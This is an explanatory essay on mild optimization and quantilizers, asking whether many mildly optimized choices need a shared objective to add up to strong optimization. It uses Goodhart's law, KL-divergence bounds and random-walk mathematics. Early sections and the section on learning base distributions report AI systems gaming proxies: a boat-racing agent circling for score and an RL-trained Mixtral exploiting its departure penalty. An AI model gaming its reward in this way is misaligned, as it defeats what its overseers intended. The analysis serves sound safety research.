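# Whether many mild choices need a shared objective to add up to strong optimization

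## What does it mean for mild choices to add up to strong optimization?

In artificial intelligence, optimizing means searching through possible actions for ones that score well on some objective. In mild optimization, the system settles for an option that scores well instead of searching for the best one. Safety researchers have proposed this because the objectives people write down for machines are usually a bit wrong, and the best option under a slightly wrong objective can be terrible. Much of the theory deals with one choice at a time, but real systems make long runs of choices. An AI agent repairing a piece of software may take hundreds of small, unremarkable actions and still produce a result that no ordinary programmer would have.

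Each choice in a run has a step objective, which is whatever the system selects that choice to achieve. A run has a consistent objective if its step objectives are the same throughout, or at least positively correlated, and consistency comes in degrees. It is an open question whether mild choices add up to strong optimization only when the run's objective is consistent, or whether a run with shifting, even contradictory, step objectives can get just as far. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as getting far.

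### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A call centre manager wants staff to solve customers' problems. Nobody can measure that directly, so the manager counts completed calls per hour as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. At first the count works, because the staff who complete more calls are mostly the ones who know their job. Then the manager ties pay to the count, and before long the top scorers are the people who hang up on anyone with a complicated problem. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what people want once someone optimizes it hard.

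Machines do the same. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It maximized its score by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. With today's language models, the proxy is often a second model trained on human ratings. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimization pushes the system toward outputs that were rare in the rating model's training data, where its ratings become unreliable.

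*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a toy example small enough to check by hand. A model can produce three outputs:

| Output | How often the model produces it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy correctly ranks A above B, and those two make up 98% of the model's outputs, so the proxy would do well in tests on ordinary outputs. But a system that takes the highest-scoring output picks C every time.

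In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) measured the effect of increasing selection pressure on 60 small tasks, each to find a hidden four-step arithmetic program. A candidate's true score was the share of eight test cases it got right. The proxy was a simple statistical model that scored a program by which instructions it contained, without running it. The researchers drew N candidates, kept the one with the highest proxy score, and raised N. The winner's proxy score rose throughout, but its true score climbed from 0.079 for a single draw to a peak near N = 512, then fell to 0.104 at N = 2,048. Selecting by running the programs reached 0.831 at that same N. In a larger version, with around ten billion possible programs, the true score levelled off without falling, at least under the pressure the researchers could apply.

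Whether selecting strictly on a proxy is just less useful than expected or actually harmful depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that if the errors follow a normal distribution, the correlation between proxy and goal falls only slowly as selection gets stricter. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the correlation can turn negative among the options that score highest on the proxy. They suggest that it can then be counterproductive to select a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. By that rule, safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, and even a correlation of 0.9 would only justify selecting about the top 48%.

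A proxy that holds up under mild optimization may still fail under stronger optimization. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. The first is regression to the mean, where the top scorers are partly lucky. The second is mistaking a correlation for a cause, like carrying an umbrella to make it rain. The third occurs in extreme cases, where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal fails. In the fourth, other agents manipulate the proxy on purpose.

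A better proxy is the obvious remedy, but it may not be enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed objective over outcomes. It proves that, under its assumptions, avoiding catastrophe would require the designer to convey a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. It also proves that, however little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some limited strength of optimization that together do better than not optimizing at all. Developers already apply limits of this kind when they penalize a language model for drifting from its pretrained version, or stop its training early.

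### One mild choice: the quantilizer

A limit on optimization needs a reference point, usually the base distribution. This is the behaviour one would expect without optimization, such as the spread of actions an ordinary person might take. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used it to design the quantilizer. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions in the base distribution by its objective and picks at random from the top fraction q. Within that fraction, actions keep their relative frequencies. With q = 1 the quantilizer copies the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero it turns into a maximizer.

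Taylor's main result takes two lines. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. The top group has total probability q, so picking from inside it means dividing by q:

Q(a) = p(a)/q for actions in the top group, and 0 for the rest.

(An action that straddles the cutoff gets slightly less.) So Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action: the quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Now give each action a hidden cost c(a) ≥ 0, some harm that the objective leaves out. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

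expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under p.

That is at most 10 times the ordinary cost for q = 0.1 and at most 100 times for q = 0.01. If an ordinary trader would crash the market with one action in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer does it with at most one in a hundred thousand. The result is attractive because the designer doesn't need to know what c is. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the idea with a large heap of apples that contains a single rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, but a maximizer whose taste is slightly off might go straight to the rotten apple.

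A quantilizer does well on the three outputs in the table unless q is very small. Copying the model gives an average true quality of 0.74. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 gets 0.88, because it drops B and picks C only slightly more often than the model does. With q = 0.1 it gets 0.80, because it picks C a fifth of the time. At q = 0.02 it picks only C and gets 0.40, the same as the maximizer.

Altair (2023), in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, asked why the agent should pick at random instead of taking the action at the 99th percentile. One reply was that always taking a single action departs further from the base distribution than sampling from a slice of it, which weakens the guarantee. Another was that a fixed percentile is fine if one already knows that the disasters lie above, say, the 99.99th.

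Carey shows that the guarantee requires a ceiling on how far the proxy can understate an action's value. Without a ceiling, the base distribution might contain large hidden harms offset by equally large hidden benefits, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits. In that case only plain imitation has any guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks. The maximizers gamed the proxy in all three, and the quantilizers outperformed them. But a quantilizer clearly beat an agent that just imitated the demonstrations on only one task, a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than the imitator on the other two.

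### Counting selection in bits

Picking from the top half of the options takes one bit of selection, picking from the top quarter takes two, and picking from the top fraction q takes log₂(1/q) bits. A top-1% choice therefore takes about 6.6 bits. The same number measures the quantilizer's departure, or how unlikely its behaviour is under the base distribution. The standard measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log₂(Q(a)/p(a)) over the actions the agent takes. For a quantilizer, Q(a)/p(a) is 1/q for every action it might take, so the average is log₂(1/q).

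Probabilities multiply across independent choices, so bits add. A hundred top-1% choices come to about 664 bits, which means that someone acting from the base distribution would have roughly a one in 10²⁰⁰ chance of landing in the top 1% every time. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the steps of a sequence are independent under the base distribution, the total departure is the sum of the departures at each step, plus a term for how much each step depends on the earlier ones. That term is never negative, so dependence between the choices can't lower the total.

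Spreading the selection over many choices also greatly reduces the number of samples needed. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, notes that one can approximate a quantilizer by training a model to imitate people, sampling from it about 1/q times and keeping the best sample. Jermyn considers this inefficient, because 1/q samples yield only log₂(1/q) bits of selection. That is right for a single choice, where 664 bits would take about 10²⁰⁰ samples, too many to ever draw. Spread over a hundred choices, the same 664 bits take a hundred samples per choice, or 10,000 in all.

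In Reddy M and Karmakar's experiment, the true score peaked at about 9 bits of selection and had mostly collapsed by 11. Those 11 bits all went into raising one score on one choice, while the 664 bits in a run of choices can go into many different things. So the 664 bits don't necessarily make a proxy like theirs fail, as they would if they counted in the same way as the 11.

### Departure and net progress

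"Strong optimization" can mean a large departure from normal behaviour, or it can mean a lot of net progress, which is how far the whole sequence of choices has moved toward one given target. A sequence can easily have one without the other.

Suppose someone furnishes an empty house with a hundred purchases, each chosen from the top 1% of what the shops stock by some criterion. If the criterion is always redness, the step objectives agree and the house ends up very red, which is strong optimization in both senses.

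If the step objectives instead vary independently, the buyer draws a new criterion for each purchase, such as redness for the lamp, age for the table and low price for the curtains. The selection still totals 664 bits, but few of the purchases make the house redder, so it ends up about as red as any other. Even if a coin toss decides whether each item comes from the reddest 1% or the bluest 1%, one colour typically outnumbers the other by only about ten items in a hundred, because a random walk's typical distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps.

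In the third case, the step objectives conflict because the buyer strictly alternates between choosing the reddest option and choosing the bluest. Net progress toward red is zero, but the departure is again 664 bits, and the house is clearly not an ordinary one.

The departure is the same each time because log₂(1/q) doesn't depend on the objective, whereas net progress can only be defined relative to a target. An agent that reliably brings about an outcome with a base probability of one in 2ᵏ must depart from the base distribution by at least k bits. Great progress toward an unlikely target therefore implies a large departure, but an agent may depart that far without making progress toward any particular target.

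The case for requiring a shared objective starts with how proxies fail. The call centre went wrong because every decision raised the same number. If the decisions' effects had cancelled out, the number would have stayed in the range where it was a useful proxy. Marklund and colleagues make a related point about robots. A robot with an untrained, random controller falls over and lies there, useless and harmless, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random but fixed objective rearranges the world. On this view, the danger comes from combining competence with a fixed objective, which a series of unrelated step objectives lacks. The analogy is loose, since neither robot competently pursues a new goal every minute.

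The case against needing a shared objective begins with the quantilizer's guarantee, which depends entirely on staying near the base distribution. The hidden cost in the derivation could fall on any unusual behaviour, including behaviour that makes no progress toward anything. One of the replies to Altair points out that a chain of a hundred 99th-percentile actions is not a 99th-percentile plan, so the bound for one choice doesn't simply carry over to the whole run, whether or not the steps share an objective. Different objectives may also favour the same actions in practice. Money, time and open options are instrumental goals, useful for many final goals, so an agent that changes its final goal every hour could still keep accumulating them.

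## Does a limit on each choice limit the whole sequence?

The quantilizer's limit on expected harm applies to a single choice. For q = 0.1, that limit is ten times the ordinary level. Over a sequence of choices, the limit usually rises with each step, and the proof does not depend on what the steps are for.

### How the ceiling multiplies

Let h be everything that has happened so far in a run, and let p(a | h) be the probability that an ordinary person would take action a at that point. A system that uses a quantilizer at every step obeys the same limit each time:

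Q(a | h) ≤ p(a | h)/q.

The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The world's responses are part of that product too, but they have the same probabilities whoever is acting, so they cancel. After n choices,

Q(run) ≤ p(run)/qⁿ.

By the same argument as for a single choice, the expected hidden cost after n choices is at most (1/q)ⁿ times the ordinary one, or 100,000 times for q = 0.1 and five choices. The bound holds even if each step ranks actions by a new objective that contradicts the last, because the proof uses only the upper limit on each action's probability.

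Some harms reach the ceiling. Suppose a market crashes exactly when all five of a firm's trades in a day come from the most aggressive tenth of trades. An ordinary trader whose trades are independent would cause a crash one day in 100,000, while a 0.1-quantilizer that ranks trades by aggressiveness would cause one every day.

Now suppose the system ranks only the first trade by aggressiveness, and the other four by unrelated things such as the size of the fee. A crash becomes a one-in-10,000 event, only ten times the ordinary rate. If the system ranks even one trade by caution, the crash never happens. But a harm that required exactly the mixture of trades the system selects would still happen every day, so the worst case is as bad as with a shared objective. Many real harms, such as debt and pollution, come from repeating one kind of excess, and a system with a shared objective is much more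 likely to cause those. Harms that require a combination of unrelated choices are probably rarer, though accidents in complicated machinery often happen that way.

### When the costs simply add

The factor stays at 1/q if the total cost is the sum of the costs of each choice and no choice affects the situation the system faces later. The single-choice limit then applies to each cost separately, so if each is at most ten times the ordinary cost, the total is at most ten times the ordinary total. If each aggressive trade costs some outsider $100 and does no other harm, five ordinary trades cost outsiders $50 on average and five quantilized ones cost them $500.

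Even if the total harm is just the sum of the harm from each choice, limiting each choice may not limit the total when earlier choices affect later ones. Suppose all the harm comes from a reckless bet with borrowed money on the fifth trade, and lenders offer the money only to someone who has just made four aggressive trades. The system is 10,000 times as likely as an ordinary trader to make those four trades, and ten times as likely to place the bet after making them, so it is again 100,000 times as likely to cause the harm.

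Taylor's original paper considers the favourable case, a series of independent games in which the objective and the hidden cost add up across games. According to MIRI, Taylor also shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as one choice. If each round is a choice, the guarantee requires costs that add up across rounds. The guarantee holds for any cost when the whole series is treated as one choice, but a fixed q then leaves very little selection for each round.

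### A thousand coin flips

Bits of departure still add up when the choices depend on each other, whatever the steps aim at. The rule is the chain rule for KL divergence:

total departure = expected sum, over all steps, of the departure at each step given what came before.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to an agent's whole lifetime. It also explains the departure in terms of evidence. When an observer watches a run that the agent produced, the departure is the amount of evidence the observer can expect to get that the run came from the agent rather than the base distribution.

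Take a counter that starts at zero and moves up or down by one, 1,000 times. An ordinary operator decides each move with a fair coin. Replace it with a coin that lands on a favoured side 60% of the time, which amounts to a very mild quantilizer with q = 5/6. Each flip adds

0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.029 bits,

so 1,000 flips add about 29 bits. That corresponds to odds of around half a billion to one that the coin wasn't fair.

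If the favoured side is always up, the counter finishes at 200 on average. With a fair coin, the end point has a standard deviation of √1,000 ≈ 31.6, so 200 is more than six standard deviations from zero and would be reached about once in 7 billion runs. If the favoured side alternates between up and down, the departure is still 29 bits, but the average end point is zero and the standard deviation is 31.0, slightly less than with a fair coin. Someone who saw the whole path, and knew which side to expect at each step, could easily tell that the coin was biased, but the final number alone would give them less than a thousandth of a bit of evidence.

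An end point's probability can stay nearly the same even when the probabilities of the paths to it change a lot. The factor by which the end point's probability changes is the average of the factors for those paths, weighted by each path's original probability. Every path to a given number has the same count of ups and downs, so with a fixed favoured side, the probabilities of all those paths and of the end point change by the same factor. With an alternating side, some of the paths become far more likely and others far less likely, and the average factor is close to 1.

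This works only if the alternation is predictable. If a new hidden fair coin toss picks the favoured side at each step, every move is again equally likely to be up or down, and even the full path shows no departure. The effect is smaller for the house buyer who tosses a coin between the reddest and the bluest 1%. To an observer who can't see the tosses, each purchase departs by about 5.6 bits instead of 6.6. So randomly varying objectives can erase some of the departure. The sequence bound still holds, but it may be far above the system's actual departure.

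### Paths, places and hidden costs

Researchers have the same problem with long runs when they use records of an old policy, or rule for choosing actions, to predict how a new one will perform. To correct for the difference between the policies, they weight each recorded run by how much likelier the new policy makes it. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* that this weight is a product with one factor per step. When the factors are independent and follow the same distribution, the weight's average square grows exponentially with the length of the run. For the 60/40 coin, it is 1.04 after one flip and about 10¹⁷ after 1,000. The number of records required is exponential in the KL divergence, so 29 bits would require roughly half a billion ordinary runs. These figures are the same whether the favoured side is fixed or alternates, so in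 either case a developer can't estimate a quantity that depends on the whole path from a modest log of normal behaviour.

The usual solution is to compare individual states instead of whole sequences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that if the next state depends only on the present state and action, it is enough to weight each state by how much more often the new policy visits it than the old policy does at that stage.

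*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gives an example in which an agent moves around a circle with an odd number of positions. One policy steps right with probability ρ and the other with probability 1 − ρ. The weight on a path grows exponentially with its length, yet in the long run both policies spend the same share of time at every position. With probabilities of 40% and 60%, a thousand steps put the two policies about 117 bits apart. The agent favors the same direction at every step, but its eventual position doesn't reveal which policy it followed, because it keeps returning to the same places. A consistent objective can move the final state far only if the world keeps the changes. An agent that favors right does take many more steps to the right, though, and in the example those steps earn the reward.

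Whether opposing steps cancel depends on whether the harm comes from the end result or from the steps themselves. If an operator turns a power station up one minute and down the next, it finishes the day at its usual output, but the swings may have worn out a turbine. If only the output at the end of the day matters, the alternation is almost harmless.

Vanessa Kosoy built a version of quantilization around places in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, posted on LessWrong. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model of the world as a set of states, where each action leads to a new state with known probabilities. Kosoy assumes that the hidden cost is a penalty attached to states, which adds up over time. Let Z(s) be the share of time the system spends in state s, with later times counting for less, and let Z₀(s) be the same share under the reference policy. The "quantilal" policy is the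 one that maximizes

expected reward − η × (the largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s) over all states),

where η sets how much weight to give the unknown penalty. The largest ratio is there because, in the worst case, the whole penalty sits on the state that the system over-visits most. If the system never spends more than ten times the ordinary share of time in any state, the expected penalty is at most ten times the ordinary one, however long the run.

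Kosoy proves that such a policy can act on the current state and time alone, and that under a standard form of discounting a computer can find it in polynomial time. Finding it is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, the policy sometimes has to choose at random.

Under this guarantee, a system that always favours up is penalised for visiting distant numbers far more than usual, while one that alternates sides barely changes its visits and is penalised almost nothing. That is right if the harm depends on the counter's position, but wrong if the swings cause it. To cover the power station, the designer would have to include the turbine's wear in the description of the state, and so would have to suspect in advance that wear matters. The single-choice guarantee was attractive partly because nobody had to know the hidden harm. Quantilal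 control still doesn't require knowing the size of the harm, but it does require a list of the states the harm could depend on and a finite model of how the world works.

### A base distribution that learns

Unlike a fair coin, whose odds stay fixed, the base distribution in practice is often a model trained to imitate people, and its predictions depend on what it has seen so far. A system with one simple objective can make a lot of progress toward it while diverging from such a model by very few bits.

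Suppose the imitator is in a new situation. It assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to the person always moving the counter up here, and otherwise predicts fair flips. An agent then moves the counter up 1,000 times in a row. The imitator gave this run a probability of at least one in 1,000, so the total departure is at most about 10 bits. Nearly all of it comes from the first dozen or so moves, after which the imitator predicts that the counter will go up. Measured against a fair coin, the same run would be a departure of 1,000 bits. An irregular series of 1,000 ups and downs, which the imitator predicted only as fair flips, would also depart from the imitator by about 1,000 bits.

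Cohen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for an agent whose total departure from an ideal Bayesian imitator of a trusted person is limited over its whole life. Once something unprecedented has happened, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible score while departing only slightly from the imitator. The size of that departure, in bits, depends mostly on how short a computer program can describe the objective and the unprecedented event. It doesn't grow with the length of the remaining run, and more training data raises it extremely slowly. The departure can be this small because a careful imitator in a new situation can't rule out simple behaviour, even behaviour that the person would never engage in. An agent can therefore stay close to the imitator even when its departure from the person is infinite.

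Real language models aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also trained one, Mixtral, by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model. The trained model exploited the fact that the original still gave simple behaviour some probability. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

When the base is an imitator, the same limit on total departure from it restrains a system with scattered, unpredictable objectives much more than it restrains a system that pursues a single simple goal. This supports the view that a shared objective matters.

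### Limiting whole plans

The natural way to keep the bound from multiplying with each choice is to treat the whole run as one choice, ranking complete plans and picking at random from the top tenth. The expected hidden harm is then at most ten times that of an ordinary plan, whether or not the harms from each step add, but the system becomes much less useful.

An example with 100 independent choices shows how much less. Under the base distribution, each choice's score is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the total score is their sum.

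| Method | Ceiling on the run's expected hidden cost, relative to ordinary behaviour | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the base distribution | 1 | 0 |
| Drop the worst 2.3% of actions at each choice | 10 | 5.5 |
| Pick from the top 10% of whole plans | 10 | 17.5 |
| Pick from the top 10% at each choice | 10¹⁰⁰ (10 if costs add and choices don't interact) | 175.5 |

Ranking whole plans is about three times as good as trimming each choice for the same guarantee, but a tenth as good as quantilizing each choice. The gap widens as the run gets longer, because the score from whole plans grows with the square root of the number of choices. With the counter, plans from the top tenth end at about 55 on average, and reaching about 190 takes plans from the top 2⁻²⁹. The biased coin needed 29 bits to reach 200, so the same number of bits gives roughly the same progress either way. Most of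 the usefulness of quantilizing each choice therefore comes from using more bits.

The reply in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* that warned about chaining 100 99th-percentile actions accepts this trade-off. Its example is an AI meant to cure cancer. Ordinary people don't cure cancer, so a system restricted to things ordinary people are likely to do won't either. The reply suggests that a chain of moderate actions might still have benefits that aren't yet well understood, even without the formal guarantee. That may be true, but it depends on what the actions are like, and the mathematics of quantilizers doesn't support it. Jermyn similarly argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a model that acts like a good person is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution.

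There is also a practical problem, because nobody can write out every possible plan and rank them. A planner could instead build its plan one action at a time, in such a way that the finished plans have the right distribution. In principle this always works. At each step, the planner takes the ordinary probability of an action and multiplies it by

(chance that an ordinary continuation ends in the top tenth after this action) / (the same chance before it).

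Over the whole run, the planner departs from an ordinary person's behavior by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. It optimizes harder when the run is going badly, and acts like an ordinary person once the run is certain to finish in the top tenth. If the choices don't interact, it may be possible to split the problem into separate small ones.

Critics object that plans rarely split up so neatly. The exact step-by-step version doesn't need neat splits, but it does need the chance that an ordinary continuation will end well, which is very hard to predict for a long task in the real world. Supporters hope that approximate splits would keep nearly the same guarantee, or that the planner could correct them by rejecting some of its samples. But small errors multiply over the run, just as the ceilings do. An estimate that makes actions up to 5% too likely at each of 100 steps could make some plans about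 130 times too likely.

Ranking whole plans also requires a single score for the entire run, which a system doesn't have if its step objectives keep changing. Such a system can still keep its ceiling at ten by limiting its total selection, for example by making one top-10% choice and copying ordinary behaviour for the other 99, or by discarding the worst 2.3% of options every time. But it can't get the extra benefit in the table's third row unless someone first decides what the whole run is for.

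## How much agreement between steps does progress need?

A long run of choices can make a lot of net progress even if its steps barely agree. To work out how much agreement this takes, we can treat the state of the world as a point and each choice as a one-unit step in some direction, so that the run is a walk. Biologists use the same mathematics to study how animals and cells spread. *Random walk models in biology* (Codling, Plank and Benhamou, 2008) reviews the main results, which are about net progress rather than departure.

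### The distance formula

The correlation between two pushes is their inner product, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. To get the squared distance from the start, add up all n pushes and take the inner product of the sum with itself. Each push paired with itself contributes 1, which makes n. Each push paired with a different one contributes the correlation between them, and there are n(n − 1) such pairs, counting both orders. If r is the average correlation over those pairs, then

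expected squared distance = n + n(n − 1)r.

The walk's typical distance is the square root of this. For 10,000 steps, it is 100 when r = 0, about 1,005 when r = 0.01, and 10,000 when r = 1.

Suppose the pushes are independent except that each one, on average, covers a fraction q of its length in a common direction. Two pushes then share only that average drift, so their correlation r is q². (With q² in place of r, the earlier formula is the one Codling and colleagues give for a biased walk.) If r is 0.01, each push covers on average 10% of its length in the common direction. On a line, a walker with this bias steps up 55% of the time, and any two of its steps match 50.5% of the time. Someone comparing pairs of steps would hardly notice the bias, yet the walk gets ten times as far as an unbiased one.

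The two parts of the formula are equal when n is about 1/r, which is roughly 100 steps for r = 0.01. The random part is larger in shorter runs. In much longer runs, the distance is close to qn, as if the walker were going straight at a tenth of full speed. Longer runs therefore need less agreement between steps. Over a million steps, a lean of 0.1% is enough for the shared part to match the random part.

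Both mildness and disagreement lower q, and their effects multiply. The biased coin in the last section had q = 0.2, because it landed on its favoured side 60% of the time and that side was always up. If the favoured side were up in only three quarters of the steps, chosen at random, q would be 0.1. The distance would still eventually grow in proportion to n.

So the formula partly supports the view that strong optimization needs a shared objective, since 10,000 uncorrelated steps get only as far as 100 steps in a straight line. But the objective needn't be shared in the ordinary sense, because goals that look unrelated in every pairwise comparison can still have enough in common for the steps to add up.

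### Objectives that drift

Now suppose there is no fixed direction, but the objective changes slowly. Let the correlation be c = 0.99 between neighbouring pushes and 0.99ᵏ between pushes k steps apart. Pushes 100 steps apart have a correlation of 0.37, and pushes 500 steps apart have almost none. The average correlation is also 0.99ᵏ if, at each step, there is a 1% chance that an unrelated objective suddenly replaces the current one.

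There are n − k pairs of steps that are k apart, so the expected squared distance is

n + 2[(n − 1)c + (n − 2)c² + … + cⁿ⁻¹].

Sherf, Uhlig and colleagues (2026), in *The active chiral random walk*, derive this sum for a walker on a grid and check its long-run behaviour in simulations. For long runs it approaches n(1 + c)/(1 − c), which is 199n for c = 0.99. The walk still spreads with the square root of n, but as if each push were about 14 times as long. Typical distances are:

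| Steps | Unrelated pushes | 10% aligned with a fixed direction | Drifting, c = 0.99 | All the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 14 | 86 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 105 | 423 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,005 | 1,404 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 14,100 | 1,000,000 |

The drifting objective is far ahead of the weak fixed lean at first. The lean catches up after about 20,000 steps and stays ahead, because its direction never changes.

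The drifting walk covers 86% of the greatest possible distance over 100 steps and about two thirds over 300. An agent that takes a few hundred actions with an objective that drifts at this rate behaves almost as if its objective were fixed. In *Correlated random walks with a finite memory range*, Bidaux and Boccara studied walkers that have a small chance p of picking a new direction at each step. In many cases, the way they spread changes after around 1/p steps. Drift therefore limits progress only in runs that are long compared with the time the objective takes to lose its original direction.

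It is also hard to tell from a short path which kind of walker made it. Ecologists have this problem with animals, which tend to keep going the way they are facing whether or not they are heading for anything. Codling and colleagues describe a 2006 test based on how an animal's straight-line distance to its end point changed along the way. The test needs only a few short paths, but it has about a 30% chance of mistaking aimless persistence for movement toward a goal. An observer of an AI agent could easily make the same mistake, although it may not matter much over a short run, since the two kinds of walker get about equally far.

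### Why the steps can't all oppose one another

A squared distance can't be negative, so the formula implies that the average correlation r can't be lower than −1/(n − 1). For two pushes the minimum is −1, when they are exact opposites. For three it is −1/2, when they point from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners. For 10,000 it is about −0.0001. The reason is easiest to see on a line, where if one push opposes a second and the second opposes a third, the first and third must agree.

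At most, conflict between steps can bring the walk back to its start. Sherf and colleagues' walker returns to its start when it reverses at every step, and never gets more than one unit away. When it always turns left, it returns every four steps. Each step is then at right angles to the one before, so neighbouring steps have zero correlation, and steps two apart cancel. Predicting progress therefore requires the correlations between steps at all separations.

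In a long run, the average correlation between steps is therefore nearly the same whether their objectives are unrelated or cancel perfectly. The average can rise much further than it can fall, and positive correlation can multiply the distance of a 10,000-step walk by 100.

In wild populations, the average correlation between steps can come close to the floor. Kelly (2022), in *The genomic scale of fluctuating selection in a natural plant population*, followed about 1.86 million variable sites in the DNA of yellow monkeyflowers on an Oregon mountain over 23 generations. Selection favoured variants associated with flowering quickly in some periods, and variants associated with growing more leaf before flowering in others. Kelly split the variance of the total change in the same way as the distance formula. Changes within the ten intervals between samples contributed 0.00551, and the cross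 terms between intervals contributed −0.00446. The total was therefore about a fifth of what independent changes would have produced. The average correlation was about −0.09, and the floor for ten steps is −0.11. Most of these sites probably have little effect on the plant's survival, and changed because of selection on other sites.

In humans the cross terms are closer to zero. *The contribution of gene flow, selection, and genetic drift* applies a similar split to ancient DNA from Britain and Bohemia. After correcting for the arrival of new populations, it finds little evidence of correlation between periods, which is roughly what an unbiased random walk would give. However, these terms would not reveal selection that reversed within a single period.

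### Many dimensions

The world has many features that can change independently. An unbiased walk has no preferred direction, so on average its squared distance is split equally among these features. After n unit steps in d dimensions, the typical distance along any one direction chosen beforehand is √(n/d). After 10,000 steps in 100 dimensions, the walk is about 100 units from its start but only about 10 units toward or away from a given target. In 10,000 dimensions, the distance toward or away from the target falls to about one unit.

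Step objectives picked at random in such a space are also unlikely to hinder or help each other much, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, as *Chaos in reason* (2026) notes.

Adding dimensions doesn't slow progress in a shared direction. If each step is 10% aligned with a common direction, 10,000 steps move the walk 1,000 units along it, whether there are two dimensions or 100. With 100 dimensions, random movement along that direction is about 10 units. The 1/r threshold compares the shared movement with random movement in all directions combined. If only progress in the common direction counts, the threshold falls to about 1/(rd), where d is the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions, that is a single step in this example. Even a weakly shared objective therefore has a bigger advantage over none when the world has more features.

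This point concerns reaching a particular target. The unbiased walk has still moved 100 units, and its direction may not matter to someone who wants all the features to stay near their present values.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, measured something similar inside language models. They recorded a model's internal state after each token, or piece of text, as it reasoned through a problem, then divided the net distance the state moved by the number of tokens. The state tended to move further and turn less when the model reached a correct answer. For one model, a score based on distance and turning ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one between 72% and 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because they measured movement in the eight directions that best separated correct from incorrect examples. Every attempt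 also had only one problem to solve, so although the experiment shows that effective reasoning is fairly direct, it doesn't show what happens when goals differ.

### Where the formula breaks down

The argument assumes that the effects of steps add together, that the space is unbounded, that each step is independent of the walk's current position, and that no change becomes permanent. Real systems don't fully meet any of these assumptions, and the departures can either raise or lower the amount of agreement that progress needs.

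Agreement between steps matters more when their effects multiply than when they add. Suppose each step multiplies or divides some quantity by 1.01. After 10,000 steps with no lean, the quantity has typically grown or shrunk by a factor of 2.7. With a 10% lean, it has grown by a factor of about 21,000. Agreement matters less when returns diminish, because later steps in the same direction then achieve less than earlier ones.

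Agreement also matters less when step lengths are very unequal. Codling and colleagues show that exponentially distributed step lengths double the squared distance of an uncorrelated walk, compared with equal steps of the same average length, so 10,000 steps averaging 1 unit end about 141 units from the start instead of 100. When extremely long steps are common enough, squared distance grows faster than the number of steps even without correlation. One drastic action can move a system further than thousands of small ones, even if none of the small ones push in the same direction.

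Edges limit how far any walk can get, so they narrow the gap in distance between walks with a shared objective and walks without one, but the walks still end up in different places. On a line with walls 50 steps either side of the start, a walker with no lean eventually spends equal time everywhere, while one with a 10% lean stays near one wall, on average about five steps from it. Similarly, market share can't exceed 100%, but a share that stays near the top is very different from one that wanders around the middle.

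#### Steps that depend on where they are

If steps tend to undo large deviations, the walk stops spreading. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in conversations of about ten turns. They measured how far small language models' predictions diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a stand-in for behaviour that sticks to the user's goal. The divergence fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing. For one model, they estimated this level at 20.4, and at 17.6 when they reminded the model of its goal.

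Part of the evidence for a restoring pull is that high readings tended to be followed by lower ones. This is weak evidence because noisy measurements do the same even when nothing pulls them back. The flat average is more convincing, but ten turns are too few to rule out slow drift.

A pull toward a state far from the start can also move a system a long way. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models repeatedly rewrote texts or programs. The results often settled down or alternated between a few versions. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), repeated rounds of training models on model output led five separate series toward the same end state. A measure of their difference fell from 0.042 to 0.019 over ten generations, whereas independent random walks would have moved apart. Whether such a pull helps or hinders progress depends on where it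 leads. The next section covers conflicting objectives that pull toward a compromise.

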